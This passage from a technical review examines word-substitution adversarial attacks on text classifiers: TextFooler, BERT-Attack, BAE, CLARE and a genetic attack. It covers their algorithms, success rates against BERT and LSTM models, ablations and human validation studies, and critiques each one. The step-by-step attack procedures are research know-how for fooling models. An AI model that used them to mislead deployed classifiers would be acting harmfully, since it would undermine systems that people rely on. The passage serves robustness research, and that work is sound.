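| MultiNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 0.57 | 78 |

Success rates range from 80% on Fake News to 96% on SNLI. The number of queries is roughly proportional to text length, at five to eight per word. The changes are not always small. On AG News, the attack replaced more than nine words in an average item of 43, and on IMDB it replaced about 13 words in an average review. Jin and colleagues give the IMDB figure as ten words or fewer, but the average was that low only for the CNN.

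On Fake News, the attack easily made the model label real articles as fake, but making it label fake articles as real was much harder. The average of 19.3% therefore probably combines very different results for the two classes.

The older classifiers did worse than BERT:

| Dataset | CNN before (%) | CNN after (%) | CNN words changed (%) | LSTM before (%) | LSTM after (%) | LSTM words changed (%) |
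|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 80.7 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| IMDB | 89.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Yelp | 93.8 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 96.0 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| AG News | 91.5 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 91.3 | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| Fake News | 96.7 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 94.0 | 16.4 | 10.1 |

On all five datasets, BERT kept more of its accuracy, and the attack had to change more words to fool it. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. Their entailment results don't fit that conclusion well. On SNLI, BERT was the most accurate model before the attack, but its accuracy fell to 4.0%, between those of two older entailment models, InferSent (3.5%) and ESIM (5.1%).

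TextFooler's results differ most from those of PWWS for the word CNN on AG News, where TextFooler succeeded in 98% of attempts and PWWS in only 37%, while changing a similar share of the words. Each group trained its own models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of a gap this large is probably due to TextFooler having more candidate replacements, since nearly every common word has neighbours in an embedding space, whether or not they are synonyms.

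Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with earlier attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded 97.0% of the time and changed 14.7%. Against InferSent on SNLI, TextFooler succeeded 95.8% of the time and the genetic attack 70.0%. But Morris and colleagues note that the genetic attack used a word threshold of 0.75 and TextFooler one of 0.5, so the comparison cannot show which attack searches better.

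The similarity scores are hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues describe them as cosines, but the program may have computed them with the same faulty formula as the filter. If they are cosines, the average of 0.57 for altered AG News texts is far below the 0.88 that the filter required at each step, which would mean that the texts drifted far from the originals. If they came from the faulty formula, 0.57 corresponds to a cosine of 0.91. The SNLI average of 0.45 would fail the filter either way, which makes sense if the program skipped the check for short texts.

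The share of words changed also accounts for nearly all the variation in average similarity. Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two and obtained an r² of 0.94 for the classification datasets and 0.97 for entailment. They take this as a sign that both measures are useful, but it suggests that average similarity is a poor indicator of whether the attack chose its replacements well.

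### Removing the ranking and the filter

To find out how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues attacked BERT again, picking the words to replace at random but changing the same share of words as in the full attack.

| Dataset | Words changed (%) | After-attack accuracy, ranked order (%) | After-attack accuracy, random order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| AG News | 22.0 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
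| SNLI | 18.5 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

This very large difference seems to conflict with the tests of PWWS, in which Ren and colleagues found saliency order hardly better than text order, but the limit on the number of changes explains much of the discrepancy. Under that limit, random order had to succeed by changing three or four words in an average MR sentence, and one or two in SNLI. Ren and colleagues let each attack continue, and those with poorer orderings often changed more words. Random order does much better without such a limit, so the experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that ranking finds damaging words quickly, but not that an attack without ranking would fail.

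They also ran the attack without the sentence-similarity filter:

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy, with filter (%) | Without (%) | Similarity, with filter | Without | Queries, with filter | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5 | 6.2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 166 | 131 |
| IMDB | 13.6 | 11.2 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1,134 | 884 |
| SNLI | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 60 | 57 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6 | 7.9 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 78 | 70 |

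Without the filter, the attack became easier and the texts less similar to the originals. The filter weakened the attack only slightly, by about five points of accuracy on MR and less elsewhere. On the entailment datasets it hardly affected similarity. Jin and colleagues attribute this to USE, which is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. A simpler explanation is the rule that skips texts under 15 words.

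In the paper's examples, the similarity filter improves the substitutions. Without it, TextFooler changed "expressive" to "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive", and "place" to "mise" in "a south of the border melrose place". With it, "place" became "spot", which is tolerable. The first phrase became "their computer animated face are very affective", which is better than "diction" but has a grammatical mistake and a word few reviewers would use.

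### The human study

Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 MR sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool the LSTM and 100 SNLI examples it had altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers with university-level education completed each task.

| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of originals (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
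| Similarity of meaning (0–1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges called each pair similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, which counted as 1, 0.5 and 0.

The study supports the claim that most of the altered texts keep their label, though a noticeable share do not. If all the SNLI pairs with different labels were invalid, the attack's success rate against BERT would fall from 96% to about 81%. Some of the disagreement may arise because judges might label even the same sentence differently on two occasions, and Jin and colleagues don't report how often that happens. The MR sentences may also be a favourable sample, because they came from attacks on the LSTM, and TextFooler changed fewer words to fool the LSTM than to fool BERT.

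Morris and colleagues object to asking raters whether two sentences are similar, because people tend to say yes if the sentences share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Independent raters who were asked whether the meaning was preserved judged the sentences less favorably.

One of the published examples should not count in the attack's favour either. Jin and colleagues cite "the big metaphorical wave" as an example of TextFooler's smooth output. Their table gives the original review as "cuts to the knot of what it actually means to face your scares", with an "overwhelming metaphorical wave". In the altered version, "core", "fears" and "big" replace "knot", "scares" and "overwhelming". The table very probably has the two versions the wrong way round, since "face your scares" looks like a synonym substitution, and if so, the reviewer wrote the smooth phrase.

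### Where the replacements go wrong

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error, though they do not count how often each occurs.

A replacement may fit a different sense of the word from the one in the sentence. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "give evidence of", which is close to "testify", but here it means "display". PWWS makes the same kind of error, and counter-fitted embeddings do not prevent it because they have only one vector per word.

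Other replacements break the grammar. For example, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues explain that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, so the tagger can let the noun "motorcycle" through. If the original program let nouns and verbs replace each other, as TextAttack's version does, the swap would have passed even with correct tags.

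The third kind of error depends on the task. Suppose the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", which follows from it. Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis makes the correct label neutral, because the premise does not mention the child's sex. In a film review, the same substitution would be harmless. A general measure of similarity cannot catch these errors reliably because it does not account for what the classifier has to decide.

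This list leaves out another problem, antonyms. Jin and colleagues released their test examples, trained models and altered texts along with the code, according to a copy of the project's description on ecosyste.ms, so other people could inspect individual successes. A GitHub user found an MR review that calls a director's portrayal of modern women "just unthinkable", which TextFooler had changed to "just imaginable". Jin and colleagues had counted this as a success against BERT. The user argued that a person would label the new sentence positive, just as BERT did, and that such cases should not lower the after-attack accuracy. Counter-fitting pushes apart only the antonyms in its dictionaries, so a pair missing from them can remain close.

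## BERT-Attack: taking replacements from a masked language model

PWWS and TextFooler give a word the same candidate replacements whatever it means in the sentence. BERT-Attack, which Li and colleagues released in April 2020, takes its candidates from a masked language model, a model trained to predict hidden words. BERT is trained this way before fine-tuning. For each position in a text, it scores every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,500 words and word fragments. Words that fit the sentence score highly, so a word can get different candidates in different sentences.

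Li and colleagues expected these candidates to be fluent enough that the attack would not need a part-of-speech tagger or have to run a sentence encoder on every altered text. But a word can fit a sentence and still mean the opposite of the original. For example, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note in *BAE* that BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good".

### The algorithm

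The attack starts from a text S and its true label, and takes these steps:

1. For each word w, submit the text with w replaced by the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. The importance of w is the resulting drop in the true label's logit, the raw score that a classifier computes before converting scores to probabilities: I(w) = o(S) − o(S with w hidden), where o is the logit.
2. Rank the words by importance and keep only the top share, ε.
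3. Run BERT once over the original text, with every word visible, and store its K best predictions for each position.
4. Take the most important word left on the list. Remove stop words from its predictions and, if the task is sentiment classification, antonyms too.
5. Try the remaining candidates in the text one at a time, and stop as soon as one changes the label. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the true label's score most, and return to step 4 for the next word.

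The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

Ranking words by the drop in the true label's logit can give a different order from ranking them by the drop in its probability, because the probability depends on the logits of all the labels. Suppose a review has a logit of 3 for positive, the true label, and 1 for negative, so the probability of positive is 0.88. Hiding one word lowers both logits by 1, so the word scores 1 even though the probability stays at 0.88. Hiding another word lowers the positive logit to 2.5 and raises the negative one to 2, so this word scores only 0.5 even though the probability falls to 0.62. An attacker who receives only probabilities cannot compute the score as Li and colleagues define it. OpenAttack's version uses probabilities and adds the new label's gain when the prediction flips, as TextFooler does.

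BERT-Attack takes the first candidate it finds that changes the label, whereas TextFooler compares all the candidates that do. BERT-Attack's approach uses fewer queries but may miss a better synonym.

Li and colleagues do not give values for K and ε. According to notes in TextAttack, based on correspondence with one of them, K was 48 and ε was 40% for most datasets. A 40% limit would allow 86 replacements in an average IMDB review, but the average attack made only nine or ten, so the limit mattered only for texts that were very hard to attack. Raising K made the attack more successful and lowered average similarity by less than 2%. Li and colleagues conclude that even the lower-ranked candidates are reasonable, but the similarity of a whole text is a weak test of whether a single replacement is reasonable.

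The antonym filter relies on the same synonym resources as the counter-fitted embeddings and applies only to sentiment tasks. It does not cover entailment tasks, where an antonym can easily turn an entailment into a contradiction and so change the correct label. OpenAttack leaves the filter off by default and TextAttack's version has none, so results from either library may include more antonyms than the original attack produced. Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated words even with the filter.

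OpenAttack's code also has a bug. It writes each candidate directly into the working text, and if none lowers the true label's probability, the last one stays there. The code does not count this as a change, so its own tally of changed words can be too low.

### Why the word stays visible

A masked language model normally predicts a hidden word. Li and colleagues leave the word visible because the context alone gives too little information about its meaning. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Leaving the words visible also saves time, since one run of BERT gives predictions for every position, while hiding them would take a separate run for each word.

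BERT-Attack cites Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019) for this choice. In *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, they used BERT to find synonyms that suit a particular sentence, such as one about a wine that is "too strong to drink".

| Treatment of "strong" | BERT's suggestions |
|---|---|
| Hidden | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| Visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| Partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

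Zhou and colleagues partly hid the word by setting a random 30% of the numbers in its vector to zero, and they recommend this method over the other two. When the word is fully visible, BERT gives it about 99.99% of the probability. The other candidates share the remaining 0.01%, which Zhou and colleagues consider an unreliable basis for choosing among them.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found valid substitutes more often when the original word was visible to BERT than when it was hidden. On one standard test set, BERT's 50 best suggestions included at least one valid substitute in 90.3% of cases with the word visible and 79.5% with it hidden. Partly hiding the word raised the figure to 94.2%. The figure for WordNet was 64.7%.

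Even when the 50 candidates include a valid substitute, the attack may choose an invalid one, because it selects the candidate that most misleads the victim model. BERT's first suggestion was a valid substitute only 9.2% of the time with the original word visible, and 5.7% with it hidden.

Running BERT only once also means that all the predictions are based on the original text, so a candidate for the fifth replacement may not suit a sentence in which four other words have changed.

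### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces called sub-words. For a split word, it makes predictions for each piece, and the attack has to join these into new words. With K predictions per piece, a word of t pieces has K^t combinations, which is 125,000 for K = 50 and t = 3. Li and colleagues use BERT to calculate the perplexity of each combination and keep the K with the lowest perplexity.

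The attack was less effective when it didn't replace split words. After-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% for attacks on MultiNLI premises. The attack also changed slightly more words and produced texts less similar to the originals, presumably because it had to replace less important words instead.

OpenAttack uses only the four best predictions for each piece and scores at most 24 combinations, so it ignores 40 of the 64 combinations for a three-piece word. It also calculates each combination's perplexity without the rest of the sentence, so the context affects which pieces are predicted but not how the finished words are ranked.

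### Results against fine-tuned BERT

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset, using the same samples as Jin and colleagues. For the entailment datasets, they attacked either the hypothesis or the premise. The table gives after-attack accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the percentage of words changed and the average number of queries.

| Dataset | Before | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic |
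|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6 | 5.1 (4.1; 273) | 6.6 (12.8; 743) | 31.0 (10.1; 6,137) |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 11.4 (4.4; 454) | 13.6 (6.1; 1,134) | 45.7 (4.9; 6,493) |
| AG News | 94.2 | 10.6 (15.4; 213) | 12.5 (22.0; 357) | 51 (16.9; 3,495) |
| Fake News | 97.8 | 15.5 (1.1; 1,558) | 19.3 (11.7; 4,403) | 58.3 (1.1; 28,508) |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4 | 7.4 (12.4; 16) | 4.0 (18.5; 60) | 14.7 (20.8; 613) |
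| SNLI, premise | 89.4 | 16.1 (9.3; 30) | 20.8 (33.4; 142) | – |
| MultiNLI, hypothesis | 85.1 | 7.9 (8.8; 19) | 9.6 (15.2; 78) | 21.8 (18.2; 692) |
| MultiNLI, premise | 85.1 | 11.9 (7.9; 44) | 25.3 (26.5; 152) | – |

On reviews and news, BERT-Attack lowers classifier accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler does. Its success rate on IMDB works out to 87.5%, against 85.0% for TextFooler, a gap that chance alone could produce with 1,000 texts. Its advantage in words changed and queries used is much larger. On Yelp, it changed about a third as many words as TextFooler and used little more than a third as many queries.

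TextFooler did better than BERT-Attack on SNLI hypotheses, which are too short to give BERT much context. Li and colleagues expected contextual candidates to work poorly on very short texts and suggested adding ordinary synonyms there. On the longer premises, BERT-Attack did better on both datasets and changed less than a third as many words as TextFooler.

The genetic attack was so slow that Li and colleagues ran it on only 50 texts each from IMDB and Fake News, so the comparison with it is rough. The IMDB figure of 45.7% can't be a share of 50, but it matches 21 out of 46. They may therefore have left out four reviews that BERT had misclassified before the attack, in which case the after-attack accuracy was 42%. The Fake News figure of 58.3% similarly matches 28 out of 48. With so few texts, the margin of error is about 14 points in either direction, which is far too small to account for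 the gap between 45.7% and 11.4%.

BERT-Attack also had looser constraints than TextFooler, which checks similarity before every replacement. According to the correspondence in TextAttack, Li and colleagues discarded texts with low USE scores only after the attack had finished, and counted them as failures. The minimum score was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI, which is low enough to exclude very little. TextAttack's developers found no way to determine these thresholds from the training data, and set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.2 for all datasets.

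Judging by the similarity scores, BERT's candidates seem further in meaning from the words they replace than TextFooler's are. On Yelp, BERT-Attack changed about six words per review and TextFooler about 20, but their average similarity scores were close, at 0.77 and 0.74. On Fake News, BERT-Attack changed about a tenth as many words as TextFooler and scored 0.81 to its 0.76. If both groups calculated the score in the same way, each of BERT-Attack's replacements altered the text considerably more.

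In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that developed BERT-Attack, later compared the two attacks using the same similarity filter. They applied USE to the 15 words around each replacement and attacked texts of up to 100 words.

| Dataset | TextFooler success (%) | BERT-Attack success (%) | TextFooler words changed (%) | BERT-Attack words changed (%) |
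|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 77.0 | 71.8 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| AG News | 56.1 | 63.4 | 23.3 | 7.9 |
| MultiNLI | 59.8 | 82.7 | 13.8 | 8.4 |

Both attacks succeeded much less often on Yelp than in their original studies, and TextFooler now had the higher success rate there. BERT-Attack still succeeded more often on the other two datasets and changed fewer words on all three. Its texts also scored better on automatic measures of fluency and grammar. On AG News, average perplexity was 62.8 for the originals, 90.6 for BERT-Attack and 331.3 for TextFooler, and BERT-Attack added 0.25 grammatical errors per text, compared with 1.43 for TextFooler. Perplexity probably overstates BERT-Attack's fluency a little, since it is computed with one language model on words selected with another for their fit.

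### How much the word order matters

Li and colleagues tested the importance ranking by attacking MultiNLI hypotheses in three different orders.

| Order | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Random | 20.2 | 12.2 |
| Least important first | 27.2 | 15.0 |

The ranking helps, but even with the worst order, the attack succeeded on 68% of the hypotheses that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 91% with the best. Most of the attack's success here must therefore come from the candidate replacements. Hypotheses are short, though, so an attack in any order soon reaches a word that affects the classification.

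The paper also reports that similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.60 without the ranking. This comparison is probably an error, because 0.68 is the score for premises in the main results, where hypotheses scored 0.55.

### Running time

Li and colleagues measured the average time each attack needed for one IMDB review.

| Attack | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack without split words | 14.2 |
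| BERT-Attack | 16.0 |
| TextFooler | 42.4 |
| Genetic | 2,582.0 |

At these speeds, BERT-Attack would take about four and a half hours to attack 1,000 reviews, and the genetic attack would take 30 days. BERT-Attack was faster than TextFooler because it made fewer queries and did not run a sentence encoder during the search.

TextAttack's documentation, however, describes its version of BERT-Attack as "super slow" and recommends considering fewer candidates. It is probably slow because its *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* code goes through every combination of candidates for a split word one at a time. With K = 48, a word of three pieces has 110,592 combinations and a word of four has 5.3 million. In Li and colleagues' test, handling split words added only 1.8 seconds to a whole review, so their program can hardly have scored every combination. If it used a cap like OpenAttack's limit of 24,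 that would explain most of the difference in speed. TextAttack also reruns BERT as the text changes and checks sentence similarity during the search.

TextAttack sorts the combinations by perplexity but never stores the sorted list, so most of the extra work has no effect on the result. It uses the first 48 valid words in their original order, and these mostly share their opening pieces and differ only in the last one. Because BERT's input includes the original word, its top prediction for an opening piece will usually be the piece already there. Candidates for rare words therefore tend to be the same word with a different ending.

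### The human study

Li and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The judges labelled the texts by majority vote and scored them from 1 to 5 for grammar and for what the paper calls semantics.

| Dataset | Version | Label accuracy | Semantics | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| | Altered | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
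| MultiNLI | Original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| | Altered | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The drop on IMDB could be chance, but the drop on MultiNLI is too large for that. It suggests that, to readers, about one altered text in five no longer had its original label. Li and colleagues explain that premises and hypotheses share many words, so replacing a shared word makes the pair harder to judge. That may well be the cause, but those altered texts still aren't valid.

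The semantics scores can't show whether the substitutions preserved the meaning. The original texts scored only 3.9 and 4.1, so the judges were evidently not rating how closely each text matched its original.

One of the published MultiNLI examples shows how difficult such cases are. The premise is "Some rooms have balconies", and the hypothesis is that all of the rooms have them. The dataset labels this pair a contradiction. BERT-Attack changed "Some" to "Many", and the model switched its answer from contradiction to neutral. The two words are not synonyms, since two rooms out of a hundred would be "some" but not "many", but the change should not affect the label. In ordinary conversation, both words imply that not all the rooms have balconies, which contradicts the hypothesis. In strict logic, neither word rules out "all", so both versions would be neutral and the dataset's label would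 be wrong. The model's inconsistency is a flaw on either reading, but on the strict one the attack corrected its answer.

"Some" is also on the standard list of English stop words in NLTK, the software library Li and colleagues used. As they describe it, their filter prevents stop words from being used as replacements but still allows them to be replaced. TextAttack never replaces stop words, so it could not produce this example.

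The paper's film-review examples are more convincing. In a hostile review, changing "story" to "plot" made the model's prediction positive, although the two words mean nearly the same thing there. In a favourable one, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which is strange English but still clearly praise.

### BAE and CLARE

BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, is one of two related attacks from 2020 that hide the word from the language model instead of leaving it visible, and that can also change a text's length. It ranks words by deleting each in turn, then either replaces a word with one of BERT's 50 best predictions or inserts a predicted word beside it. Replacements must have the same part of speech as the original word, and all altered texts must have a USE cosine similarity of at least 0.8. According to TextAttack, BAE uses only whole words, so it avoids the problem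 of combining word pieces.

When BAE could only replace words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. On MR, it left BERT with 44.1% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words predicted by BERT have little effect on a classifier built from the same model. BERT-Attack's results make that explanation doubtful, and BAE's stricter filters may matter more. Allowing BAE to both replace a word and insert one beside it lowered BERT's accuracy on MR to 19.2%.

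Insertion also exposes a weakness in the similarity score. Texts with both insertions and replacements had higher USE scores than those with replacements alone, because inserted words leave the rest of the sentence in place. But human judges found them less natural and labelled them correctly less often. The judges correctly labelled about 85% of the texts with replacements alone, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals.

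CLARE, an attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, considers three changes at each position. It can replace a word, insert one after it, or merge two neighbouring words into one, as when "cybersecurity chief" becomes "chief". Its candidates come from a small version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and must meet a minimum probability and a minimum similarity. CLARE tests the candidates before it ranks the positions, whereas BERT-Attack ranks positions before testing whether they have an effective replacement. CLARE then starts with the change that lowers the true label's probability most.

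On AG News, CLARE succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack under the same similarity filter. Limiting CLARE to replacements reduced its success rate to 66.7%, so most of its lead came from the other kinds of change it makes. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the minimum probability, success rose to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled and average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

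Inserted words can also add information. CLARE changed a report about delivering "live television" to mobile phones into one about "cable television", and a restaurant review that praised a broth for not tasting "like hot water" into one that said it "doesn't just taste bland like hot water". The second change implies that the broth is bland, so the model's negative label was partly justified.

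## The genetic attack: breeding altered texts by selection, crossover and mutation

The genetic attack keeps 60 altered texts at once and combines the better ones to produce new texts. It came out in 2018, before PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which each build a single altered text and never restore a word they have replaced.

Genetic algorithms take their vocabulary from biology. The texts form a population, and each round of the search produces a new generation. A text's fitness score measures how close it comes to the goal, and fitter texts are more likely to become parents. Crossover combines two parents into a child, and mutation then makes a small random change to the child.

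Alzantot and colleagues designed a targeted attack, so fitness is the probability that the victim model gives to one particular wrong label. For a film review, that label is the opposite sentiment. For SNLI, the attack tries to turn entailment into contradiction, or the reverse, and skips neutral pairs.

### The Perturb routine

Every replacement comes from a routine called Perturb, which changes one word at a time:

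1. Pick a word at random, with a probability proportional to the number of neighbours it has within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. Never pick common articles and prepositions.
2. Take the word's 8 nearest neighbours, and discard any that are further away than 0.5.
3. Put each remaining neighbour into the text, score the fit with a language model, and keep the 4 with the highest scores.
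4. Submit those texts to the victim model, and keep the one with the highest probability for the target label.

Perturb is four times as likely to pick a word with eight neighbours as a word with two. This favours words with many possible replacements, whether or not they affect the classifier's prediction. The attack doesn't rank words by importance, so only the fitness of the texts it produces indicates which words matter.

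The language-model filter can let through poor substitutes because it only compares candidates with one another. If a word has just four neighbours within the distance limit, all four pass, however badly they fit. The filter also uses very little context. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that the language model was so slow that Alzantot and colleagues could give it only one word on either side of the replacement.

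The distance limit probably applies to squared distances. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2cos. A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, while a squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, the threshold Morris and colleagues give. TextAttack also calls the setting "max_mse_dist", where "mse" normally stands for mean squared error.

### From one generation to the next

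The attack calls Perturb on the original text 60 times, which gives 60 texts with one changed word each. It then repeats the following steps for at most 20 generations:

1. Measure the fitness of every text. If the model gives the fittest text the target label, return that text and stop.
2. Otherwise, copy the fittest text into the next generation unchanged.
3. For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
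4. Make a child by taking each word from one parent or the other with equal chance, then call Perturb on the child.

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "a dull story with wooden acting" negative, the target label is positive, and the population has three texts. Their fitness values add up to 0.60, so each text's chance of selection is its fitness divided by 0.60.

| Text | Fitness | Chance of selection |
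|---|---|---|
| a dull tale with wooden acting | 0.10 | 1/6 |
| a dull story with stilted acting | 0.20 | 1/3 |
| a tedious story with wooden acting | 0.30 | 1/2 |

The classifier still labels all three texts negative, so no single change is enough. The "tedious" text goes into the next generation unchanged, and the attack has to fill two more places. For each place, the chance of drawing the "stilted" and "tedious" texts as parents, in either order, is 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. These parents differ at two positions, so crossover has four equally likely results: the first parent, the second parent, the original sentence, or "a tedious story with stilted acting". If the classifier gives this last sentence a positive probability of 0.55, the attack has succeeded by combining the two changes.

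The attack calls Perturb on each child before checking any labels, so it does not detect this success immediately. Perturb might replace "story" with "tale" and raise the probability to 0.58. The attack would then return a text with three changes when two were enough.

A greedy search could find the same pair by accepting "tedious" first and then adding "stilted". Keeping a population helps when the most damaging first change combines badly with later ones, because texts without that change can survive. Crossover can also restore an original word.

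On average a child inherits half of each parent's changes, so crossover alone does not increase the average number of changed words, but an individual child can inherit far more. If a different 20% of the words are changed in each parent, a child could have up to 40% changed. Yoo and colleagues point out that the original program does not check constraints after crossover. Their version retries crossover up to 20 times and, if no child meets the constraints, uses one of the parents.

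Other attacks cut the parent texts at a point and join a fragment from each, instead of mixing them word by word. One attack from 2019 does this, according to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Cutting at a point keeps neighbouring words together, so fewer replacements end up beside words they were not chosen to fit.

### The number of queries

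The settings put a ceiling on the cost. Each call to Perturb submits at most four texts, so the first population takes up to 60 × 4 = 240 queries and each later generation up to 59 × 4 = 236. Over 20 generations, the total is

240 + 20 × 236 = 4,960

If the program submits all 60 texts again in each generation to measure their fitness, it needs another 1,200 queries, for a total of 6,160. The calculation does not include text length, although a long text may need more generations.

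Using TextFooler's constraints on MR, Morris and colleagues found that the genetic search needed an average of 3,226 queries. That was over 40 times as many as TextFooler's greedy search needed, though the greedy search succeeded slightly less often. When Li and colleagues compared the genetic attack with BERT-Attack, its average query counts on IMDB and Fake News were above the ceiling, so they must have used different settings or a program that tests more candidates.

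Smaller populations require less computation. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes a similar genetic search with a population of only 10 texts and 10 generations, but it still took about 250% more time per text than greedy search.

### Results on reviews and entailment

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified 90% of IMDB reviews correctly and an SNLI model with 83% accuracy. They sampled 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the models had classified correctly, and limited the reviews to 100 words, less than half the average length. As a baseline, they applied Perturb greedily to a single text.

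| Attack | IMDB success (%) | IMDB words changed (%) | SNLI success (%) | SNLI words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy use of Perturb | 52 | 19 | – | – |
| Genetic | 97 | 14.7 | 70 | 23 |

The genetic attack did much better than the greedy version on IMDB and changed fewer words, but crossover and selection may not be the reason. The greedy version needs about 80 queries to change 20 words of a 100-word review with Perturb, while the genetic attack could make thousands. A fairer baseline would have restarted the greedy version many times and kept the best result. The greedy version also picked words at random, which made it weaker than an attack that ranks words by importance.

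Alzantot and colleagues report that they did not run the baseline on SNLI because it never succeeded when limited to changing at most 25% of the words. This is surprising, since their example of changing "runner" to "racer" needs only one call to Perturb.

Alzantot et al. attribute the lower success rate on SNLI to short hypotheses, which usually leave room for only two replacements. Successful attacks replaced 23% of the words on average, so most used nearly the whole allowance. The choice of target probably also mattered, since a switch from entailment to neutral did not count as a success.

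Some of the published examples are convincing. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" became "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". With two more words changed elsewhere, the LSTM's prediction went from 78% negative to 60% positive. In another review, replacing "trite" with "petty" flipped the label, but the LSTM had been only 50.5% confident in the correct one.

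The SNLI examples include looser substitutions. In one, the premise describes a girl in shorts fishing at a pond, and the hypothesis is "A girl wearing a dress looks off a cliff". The attack changed "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine", and the model switched from contradiction to entailment. The new words are not synonyms of the old ones, but the correct label is still contradiction, so the model's answer is wrong.

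Successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds per review and 5 seconds per SNLI pair. Li and colleagues' average for a review was about 60 times as long, but they attacked BERT, which is slower than a small LSTM, and they may not have shortened the reviews.

### The study with 20 volunteers

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also compared 100 originals with their altered versions, giving an average rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

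The first result supports the claim that most altered reviews keep their sentiment. If every mismatched answer came from a review whose sentiment had changed, the success rate on IMDB would fall from 97% to about 90%. The true drop is probably smaller, because people also misread some unaltered reviews, but the volunteers did not label the originals, so the two causes cannot be separated.

Alzantot and colleagues conclude from the second result that the perceived difference is small, but the midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so the volunteers rated the average pair only slightly nearer to "very similar" than to "very different". The volunteers did not judge any SNLI examples, where a small change of meaning is more likely to change the correct label.

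*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) ran a similar test on a later genetic attack, showing 34 computer science students and researchers pairs of original and altered texts. They gave both versions the same label 94% of the time and judged 85% of the pairs to have the same meaning. But they saw both versions together, which may have encouraged them to repeat the label.

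### How meaning can drift, and the faster variant

The 2018 attack can replace the same word repeatedly, because Perturb looks up neighbours of the word currently in the text, not the original. In a hypothetical example, "good" could become "decent", then "passable", then "mediocre" and finally "poor", which contradicts "good" even though each substitution is tolerable on its own.

The distance limit does not prevent this because, like TextFooler's sentence filter, it applies to one step at a time. If each new word has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the word it replaces, the third replacement could have a negative cosine similarity with the original word. The cap on changed words does not prevent it either, because a word counts as one change however many times the attack replaces it.

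Jia and colleagues tested how far such chains can reach by grouping together all words connected by a chain of neighbours. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The chain from "good" to "bad" may be too long for an attack to complete in 20 generations. But Perturb always chooses the candidate that most favours the target label, so in sentiment classification it systematically tends to move towards words of the opposite sentiment.

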